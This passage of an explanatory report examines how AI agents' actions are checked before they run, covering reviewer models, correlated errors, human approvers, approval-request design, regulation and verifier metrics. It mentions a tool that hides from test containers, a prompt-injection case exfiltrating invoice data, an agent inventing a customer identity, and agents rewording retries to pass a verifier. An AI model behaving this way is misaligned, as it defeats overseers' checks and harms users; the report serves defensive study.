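Like EffectMatch, CAPER doesn't help with actions the system can't undo, such as refunds. A malicious tool might also detect the container and act harmlessly until the real run, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. The tests didn't include attackers who adapted to CAPER in these ways.

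### Precision before recall

The risk that users will turn off a noisy reviewer shaped the design of OpenAI's code reviewer, which comments on pull requests but doesn't block them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put *precision*, the share of its comments that are correct, before *recall*, the share of real problems that it finds. The reviewer should comment when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. If $P$ is the probability that the comment is correct, the value of making it is

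$$P\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verify}} - (1-P)\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where the three costs are the harm that a correct comment prevents, the effort of checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{verify}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

Suppose that a correct comment saves 30 minutes of work, checking it takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should comment only if the comment has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. If a correct comment instead saves 3,000 minutes of repairs, the threshold drops to about 0.5%. OpenAI's preference for precision therefore suits code review, where most mistakes are easy to fix and tests or colleagues may still find them. It is poorly suited to a check before an irreversible action, unless false alarms are so frequent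 that users remove the check.

When OpenAI trains models to write code, the automatic checks try to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less than in deployment because no developer has to read them. The training checks can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer has to infer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single reviewer used for both purposes could fail at both.

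The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely. Authors change their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for comments on code written by people. These two rates measure precision only roughly, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. In a separate comparison, the model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code. Better evidence also reduced both kinds of error in CAPER's tests.

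### Errors that models share

Codex's coding agent and the reviewer that checks its code use the same underlying model. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in Codex's code. The model may overlook its own kind of mistake, or the bugs in Codex's code may just have been harder to find. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code in everyday use.

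Other research suggests that shared blind spots are likely to be a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model graded other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When the grader and the other model chose the same wrong answer, the grader marked it as correct. Each grader therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family.

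A reviewer from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares three leading models from different providers as judges of which of two answers is better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one.

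The effect on a pair of reviewers is easy to calculate. If each has miss rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss a bad action is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose the shop uses two reviewer models that each miss 8% of bad refunds, and either can veto a refund. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.64% of bad refunds. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 4.8%, so the second reviewer catches only about 40% of what the first one misses. That correlation comes from judging answers and may not be the same for refunds or shell commands.

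A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading work against written criteria. The two types made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more capable models, so passing doubtful cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. The study covered only two decision models, and it tested grading rather than approving actions. A fixed rule or an observed effect is likely to add more than another model's opinion on the same text, because it need not depend on how a model reads that text.

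Models also judge their own actions more leniently when the conversation attributes those actions to them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions presented either in a fresh conversation as material from the user or as something the model itself had just written or done. In one coding test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed hostile instructions when the code was presented as its own.

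The bias also made it harder for models to tell good code from bad. Khullar and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if the reviewer always rates working code above faulty code and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The score fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.92 when the model rated its code in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. More reasoning didn't consistently help. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code caused almost no bias.

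A separate call to the same model can therefore avoid this bias, as long as the software presents the agent's actions as material to judge and not as the reviewer's own earlier turns. A separate call doesn't remove errors that come from shared training. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weak or absent when models rated actions that people or other models had produced. A self-reviewing agent may therefore do well when tested on a fixed set of such examples and still be too lenient with its own actions once deployed.

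## Checking with human approvers

R2 sends a $250 refund to an employee because neither the agent nor the verifier has the authority to approve it. The employee can also be held responsible for the decision and may know something that isn't in any database. These are good reasons to involve a person, but a person may still miss a bad action. In recent experiments, people often approved actions they should have stopped.

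### Authority, accountability and knowledge

If a reviewer model, rather than an employee, approved the $250 refund, the agent would break R2 even if the customer deserved the money. This would be true however accurate the model was, because the shop decides who has the authority to approve it.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe accountability as a procedure in which someone must answer to a forum that can question them, judge them and require a correction. A log of who approved an action is only evidence for that procedure. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank may need a human checkpoint for accountability even if the person rarely intervenes. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed for TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, wants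 companies to name the responsible person and let that person stop an action without penalty.

An employee's knowledge can fill gaps in the conditions. The employee may know that the supplier warned the shop about a faulty batch, or that the customer phoned yesterday and accepted a replacement. But the agent can also know things that the approver doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. She knows how much the company values reliability over performance. The agent has found a hidden fault in the code that its proposed change would expose, causing login failures. If she approves the change without learning of the fault, her knowledge of the company's priorities can't prevent the failures.

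### The 1,053-tester experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's classifier.

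| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. If either could veto a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to every prompt would lower the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

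Part of the reason is that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their errors were independent, people would have stopped the same share of the classifier's 116 misses as of all the commands:

$$116 \times \frac{143}{1{,}053} \approx 16.$$

They stopped 6. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. Six is a small number, and if the same few commands appeared in many sessions, one well-disguised command could account for much of the shortfall. But even 16 extra catches would have been few for more than a thousand decisions.

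The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers probably became less careful as they got used to the prompts, although those who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people respond after catching one. The commands were also blatant, so the classifier's 89% may not carry over to subtler mistakes. The comparison covers only misses, not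 how often people or the classifier stopped acceptable commands.

Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

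The experiment tested whether people detect danger, but there are other reasons to ask them. The shop still needs an employee for R2, even if employees often miss mistakes. It shouldn't rely on that employee to catch what the fraud check missed.

### Rejected prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

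The approval rate can't establish that on its own. If 1% of the commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. A user may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to organise the code. Neither figure measures how many rejections were right. The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse when they have an opinion about the agent's proposal. A plan describes aims and methods that the user can compare with what they wanted, whereas a shell command may mean little to them.

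Some products therefore ask people to approve a plan once instead of every step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. This reduces the number of decisions, but the person approves steps whose details don't exist yet. An employee might reasonably approve a plan to refund everyone who bought a faulty kettle, and the agent might then select the wrong batch. Approving the plan settles only what the agent is trying to do, so the shop would still need to check each refund against the batch number and its other rules.

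### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and check its output too little. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls it a predictable response to systems that really are reliable. When a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one of its outputs can feel irrational.

Suppose 3 of the agent's next 1,000 refunds are bad. An employee who spends half a minute checking each refund needs more than eight hours, while one who approves everything without reading finishes in a few minutes and is right 997 times. If the shop also judges employees by how fast they clear the queue, reminders to read carefully are unlikely to help much.

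Researchers documented this behaviour long before language models could act. Shi and DiFranzo cite Parasuraman and Riley, who showed in 1997 that people rely on automation too much or too little when they misjudge it. They also cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people accepted an AI's recommendation when checking it took more effort than trusting it. Other studies found that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, and that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make checking easier. An approval prompt combines these problems because it is familiar, the action is usually good, and checking it interrupts other work.

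Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavier use of agents might explain both the knowledge and the habit, but the association remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

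Developers who inspected *diffs*, the line-by-line changes to files, reported that they less often approved several risky types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, or a diff may give them something concrete to judge. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by varying what the approval prompt shows.

### What changes when the prompt shows more

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, an agent prepares invoices for an outside auditor, and the user has told it to send only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and then ask to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can see the problem only if they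 know what went into the file several steps earlier.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the prompt to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact parameters. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor.

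| Prompt | Miss rate | False-block rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Showing more information went with fewer misses, but people also refused more acceptable requests and took longer. The benefit of the last addition, stating the combined effect, is less certain than the table suggests. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, it lowered the miss rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The last two versions each failed on 7 of 30 requests where the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

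Half of the requests in this experiment were bad, so the participants had good reason to stay alert. An approver who sees one bad request in a thousand probably won't spend 38 seconds reading each log. The combined statement also depends on the software that produces it, which detected 89.2% of violations in the researchers' separate test. If the software misses a violation, the approver gets a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

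Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Of these actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and 7 went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model handled 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. A third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

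People who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach. The second group stopped 53.9%, and the third, which had standing rules, stopped only about 40%. The rules protected people less because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Writing the rules may have made participants feel that the assistant was already under control, but Yan's experiment doesn't test that explanation.

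What counts as a "miss" is also doubtful here. In the first group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Someone who reads that the assistant proposes to call the airport and agrees has arguably consented, so counting the approval as an error means assuming that the person wants nothing beyond the original request. The comparison between groups is also weakened because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

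People stopped 14% of the bad actions in Anthropic's experiment, 45% to 76% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and about 60% in Yan's when they judged every action. The experiments used different people and different actions, so the differences in results can't be attributed to one cause. But the 14% comes from the experiment that hid one bad action among many technical prompts, which is also the closest to how developers encounter such prompts. A company that wants its employees to stop more bad actions should send them fewer requests and make each one easier to judge.

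### An approval request for the $250 refund

Many approval requests leave out information the person needs to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fall into both groups. One uninformative prompt requested approval for `python3 setup.py` without showing what the script does.

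Suppose the $250 refund is for a coffee machine. A poor request would read "The agent wants to use the refund tool. Approve?" A better one has five parts:

| Part | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Target | Order 6031, one coffee machine |
| Present state | The customer paid $250 and has received no refund for this order. The identity and fraud checks have passed. |
| Exact change | Pay $250 to the card used for the purchase. The shop can't recall the payment. |
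| Reason | The refund exceeds the $200 limit. The customer wrote, "The pump stopped after a week." |
| Ways to answer | Approve, refuse or ask the customer a question. Without an answer, the shop pays nothing. |

The shop's software should fill in the first three parts from the order database, the payment ledger and the proposed action. If the agent wrote them, it could repeat its mistake in the request. The enforcement point should still bind the approval to these details and give it a time limit.

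The present state should include earlier actions that affect how the proposed one should be judged. If the same customer has received three other refunds this month, the employee should see how many there were and their total value. Hossain and colleagues also recommend linking every statement to the events that support it and marking where evidence is missing.

The request should also show whether the shop can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making this visible so that people don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky. Its participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. An employee may slow down for a "can't recall the payment" warning if it appears on one request in twenty, but will soon ignore it if it appears on every request.

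The reason needs the most care, because a persuasive one can lead the employee to accept it without thinking the request through. The software should show which rule triggered the request, quote the customer's words, and label any explanation from the agent as the agent's. It shouldn't recommend an answer. In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, the prompts described the action without a recommendation, so the person made the judgement.

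Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If the employee has to write a justification for every refusal but can approve with one click, the shop is encouraging approvals. Asking the customer a question is useful when the employee can't decide and would otherwise have to guess or leave the request in the queue.

Even a well-designed approval request protects only against what it covers. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker could always get money out by splitting a payment into amounts too small to need approval, unless the system also limited the total. R2 has the same gap because it applies to each refund separately.

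### The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must also enable the people responsible to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

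The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products under existing EU safety laws. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk under either annex, but an agent that decides who gets a loan could be.

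Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, except for some uses in areas such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, people must be able to oversee them effectively. A company could require approval for every action and still fall short of this if its employees have neither the time nor the information to review them properly.

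Singapore's framework for finance is closer to a check on proposed actions. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR covers what an agent is authorised to do, how the institution assesses a proposed action before it runs, and which records the institution keeps for reviewing actions and fixing problems. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for actions such as payments, trading orders and credit applications, and that it also sets out how to trigger human review before an action runs.

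SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. In a separate framework, the Singapore government agency IMDA says that people must remain accountable for agents, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Both frameworks leave institutions to decide which actions a person should check.

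An institution that relies on approvals also needs evidence that approvers are checking the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy allows. It proposes recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting proposals with serious errors that the system will block whatever the approver decides. For example, the shop could ask its employees to approve a $250 refund for a $25 order. If they approve it, the shop loses no money and learns that they aren't comparing the refund with the price.

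## Measuring whether the check works

The shop can test its employees by planting a $250 refund for a $25 order. It can test a program or a reviewer model the same way, by submitting actions whose correct verdict it already knows and counting the mistakes. The results are easy to misread because bad actions are rare and a verifier that makes few mistakes can still prevent the agent from finishing its work.

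### From labelled actions to finished tasks

To test the verifier for its refund agent, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the agent's past proposals. Two people decide from the written policy which ones the verifier should stop, without seeing its verdicts, and the shop records how often they disagree.
2. Construct bad proposals of the kinds the shop fears most, each with an acceptable twin that differs only in the detail that matters.
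3. Run the verifier on the real and constructed sets, and report the miss rate and false-block rate separately for each. Count asks and errors separately too, because an ask stops a bad action only if the person who answers refuses it.
4. Attach an interval to every rate.
5. Let the agent work through whole tasks with the check on and with it off, and count the tasks it finishes and the rules it breaks.

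The second step is necessary because real misses are hard to find. If 20 of 10,000 proposals are bad and the verifier misses 17% of them, 3 or 4 bad actions are hidden among more than 9,900 allowed ones. A random sample of 500 allowed actions would probably contain none.

Real cases are biased towards actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions leaves out any dangerous action that everybody overlooked. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people do, its true miss rate on overeager actions is higher than the measured 17%.

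A miss rate also applies only to the kind of action in the test. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model from Meta, missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the hostile instructions in AgentDojo, although its false-block rates were almost the same (9% and 10%). The classifier in Claude Code had a far higher miss rate on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote than in Anthropic's own test. A vendor's figure for shell commands is therefore little help in predicting how a verifier will judge refunds.

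### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. Applying the error rates that Anthropic published for Claude Code's classifier, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, gives these expected numbers:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16.6 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 39.9 | 9,940.1 | 9,980 |
| Total | 56.5 | 9,943.5 | 10,000 |

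About 17 blocks are right and 40 are wrong, so under a third of the blocks stop something dangerous. With $q$ as the share of actions that are dangerous, $m$ as the miss rate and $f$ as the false-block rate, the share of correct blocks, or precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 20 actions are dangerous. If 200 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same classifier would have a precision of 81%.

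Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative here. The classifier's accuracy is 99.6%, but a verifier that allows everything would score 99.8%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) recommends reporting precision and recall separately because many correct verdicts on harmless records can hide a large number of missed risks.

Detectors that score well on balanced tests can still raise mostly false alarms when rogue behaviour is rare. *StepShield* (2026) describes a model-based judge that caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In the test set, where 8.1% of cases were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were right. If only 0.2% were rogue, about 3% of its alerts would be right.

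*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless run. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that were true, was 7.6% on the usual mix of harmless runs, 11.7% when all the harmless runs were plainly benign, and 3.9% when all were of a harder kind that the detector flags more often. A report of precision should therefore state how common the bad actions were and which acceptable ones the test included.

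### How many test cases are enough

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about 9 misses, and a different 52 cases might have produced 5 or 14. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If someone repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent cases, Wilson's formula gives

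$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 misses in 52 | 9% to 30% |
| 40 false blocks in 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 0 misses in 5 | 0% to 43% |
| 0 misses in 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 0 misses in 300 | 0% to 1.3% |

The classifier might therefore miss from 2 to 6 of the 20 dangerous actions in the example. Anthropic would need roughly 220 real overeager actions to narrow the interval to about 5 percentage points either side of 17%, and about 600 to narrow it to 3 points.

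A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence, as the last three rows show. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) acknowledges that it measured false alarms on only 35 correct patches, and that its 20 repeated runs could show only that one model's verdicts flip less than about 16% of the time.

The formula assumes independent cases, and repeated runs of one case are not independent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against each Claude model in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the formula would put the success rate below 0.5%. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test has only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit is 5%.

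### Five attempts at something dangerous

An agent that works for hours may propose more than one dangerous action. If it proposes five, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the verifier, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^5 \approx 61\%.$$

Some researchers count by the run, which makes the same verifier look much better. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as caught if the guardrail intervenes at least once before the run ends. By that measure, the verifier catches $1 - 0.17^5$, or 99.99%, of runs with five dangerous actions, even though it allows at least one of the five in 61% of those runs. Counting this way makes sense if the first intervention ends the run, but it is misleading if the agent carries on.

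The five attempts may not be independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. If the agent proposes the same force push five times after the same vague request, the classifier will probably make the same judgement each time. If all five verdicts always agree, the chance that any attempt gets through is only 17%.

Retries can also push the figure above 61%, because an agent that learns why the verifier refused its first attempt may word the next one so that it passes. A limit on denials lowers the figure. Claude Code returns approvals to the user after three denials in a row, so if the attempts follow one another directly, the chance that one of them passes before then is 43%. The tester can't calculate which effect is larger from single actions, and so has to run whole sessions and count those in which a dangerous action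 took effect.

### When to deny and when to ask

The error rates alone don't determine how cautious a verifier should be, because the two errors have different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, $B$ the cost of blocking an acceptable action and $M$ the cost of missing a harmful one. Allowing the action costs $pM$ on average, and denying it costs $(1-p)B$. Denying is cheaper when $pM > (1-p)B$, which rearranges to

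$$p > \frac{B}{B+M}.$$

Suppose the shop's agent wants to send a supplier a list of returned kettles. If the list contains customers' addresses, sending it costs the shop $5,000. If the list is harmless and the verifier denies the message, an employee has to send it by hand, which costs $20. The verifier should therefore deny the message if the probability that the list contains addresses is above $20/5{,}020$, or about 0.4%. Even if the verifier estimates a 99.5% probability that the list is harmless, the remaining 0.5% is above that threshold, so it should deny the message.

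The verifier could instead ask an employee. Let $c$ be the cost of a review and $h$ the share of harmful actions that the employee stops. Assume for now that the employee never refuses a harmless action. Asking then costs $c + p(1-h)M$, which is less than the cost of allowing when

$$p\,h\,M > c.$$

The table compares two approvers, assuming that a review costs $2 and 0.2% of such messages are harmful. The weaker one catches 13.6% of the harmful messages, the same rate as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, and the better one catches 90%.

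| Verdict | Average cost per message |
|---|---|
| Allow | $10.00 |
| Ask, $h = 0.136$ | $10.64 |
| Ask, $h = 0.9$ | $3.00 |
| Deny | $19.96 |

Each review costs $2. The weaker approver prevents $1.36 of harm per message, so the shop would do better to allow the message without a review. The better approver prevents $9.00 of harm per message.

Asking is cheaper than denying when $p$ is below $(B-c)/(B+(1-h)M)$. Given both limits, asking is the best verdict when $p$ is between 0.29% and 0.41% for the weaker approver, and between 0.04% and 3.5% for the better one. With an approver who rarely catches anything, "ask" is almost never the cheapest verdict, although the shop still needs it for R2.

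Asking is less worthwhile for two reasons. First, people sometimes refuse acceptable actions, as they did for 14% of the requests in the best version of Hossain and colleagues' prompt experiment. If the shop's employees do the same, each harmless message they review costs another $2.84 on average. The weaker approver is then never worth asking, and the better one is worth asking only when $p$ is above about 0.11%. Second, the catch rate falls when the verifier asks often. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 prompts had a catch rate of about 5%, and at that rate a $2 review pays for itself only when $p$ is above 0.8%.

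The cost calculation also shows why the classifier in the earlier example can be worthwhile despite its low precision. If each of the 20 dangerous actions would cost $5,000 and each false block costs $20, the classifier prevents about $83,000 of harm in exchange for $800 of wasted work. Anthropic says that a false block in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry, which costs even less. The weakest part of the calculation is $p$, because a model's stated confidence can't be treated as a probability of harm until someone has checked it against outcomes, and checking a threshold of 0.4% requires a great many outcomes.

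### The Verifier Tax

These figures all concern single actions or messages, but the shop wants the agent to give customers the refunds they are owed without breaking any rules. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents both complete the task and follow the rules. It used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the correct one.

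For episode $i$, let $R_i$ be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the agent broke a safety rule at any point. Over $n$ episodes,

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{safe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i(1 - V_i),$$

and *unsafe success* is the difference between the two. If the shop's agent pays the correct $80 refund but skips the identity check, that is an unsafe success. The rules in the study required the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, to get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction, and to use only identifiers that it had actually been given or looked up.

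The researchers tested three designs. In the first, the agent's tool calls ran unchecked. In the second, one copy of the model planned, another acted and a third verified each action using only general guidance. The third design added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions. The researchers ran each design three times on each of 165 tasks with two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

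| Model and domain | Success, no check | Safe success, no check | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier stopped up to 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet safe success stayed below 5%. The gap is partly due to Sah and colleagues counting interceptions by proposal. If the verifier refused three proposals in one turn, the system ran the last of them anyway, so that turn could add three interceptions to the count and still end in a broken rule.

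The verifier's instructions seem to account for a larger part. In retail, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes contained an identifier that the agent had made up or couldn't trace to a source. In one episode without a check, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The verifier was instructed to approve every customer search, so it would have approved this one too. The 94.1% therefore probably leaves out the most common violation. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in the earlier record.

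After an intervention, the agent's success rate ranged from almost zero in retail to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks. These recovery rates are low, but the agents rarely succeeded even without an intervention. Across both checked designs, they succeeded in 21.3% of episodes without any refusal or tool error and in 18.7% of episodes with verifier refusals but no tool errors. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is also based on only three safety refusals, none of which led to success. By Wilson's formula, zero out of three is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%.

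Some recoveries worked as intended. In one, a customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The agent was about to pay, but the verifier blocked the refund because the booking record was more than a day old. The agent then explained the rule, held to it when the customer insisted, and correctly transferred the conversation to a person.

The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation. The checked designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked one. They also added a planning step, and no design had a planner without a verifier, so how much of the increase came from the check alone is unknown.

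Three features of the study limit how far its results apply. Both models are small, with 20 and 9 billion parameters. The same model planned, acted and verified, so the verifier was probably prone to the same mistakes as the agent. And after three refusals in one turn, the system ran the last refused proposal anyway. This is a serious flaw in a safety check, but it had little effect on the results. It happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them all as failures changes the outcome of one episode.

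The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the gap between blocking bad actions and completing tasks safely the most consequential finding from any single study it covers. That study, by Sah and colleagues, supports measuring the two separately. It gives much less support to the idea that verifiers make agents fail, because adding a verifier hardly changed how often agents succeeded, and they almost never completed tasks safely even without one.

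### Stronger agents and better recovery

A check can even increase the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used four fixed rules to check an agent's actions on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so the task fails, but the agent doesn't know because it gets no error message. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to do something else.

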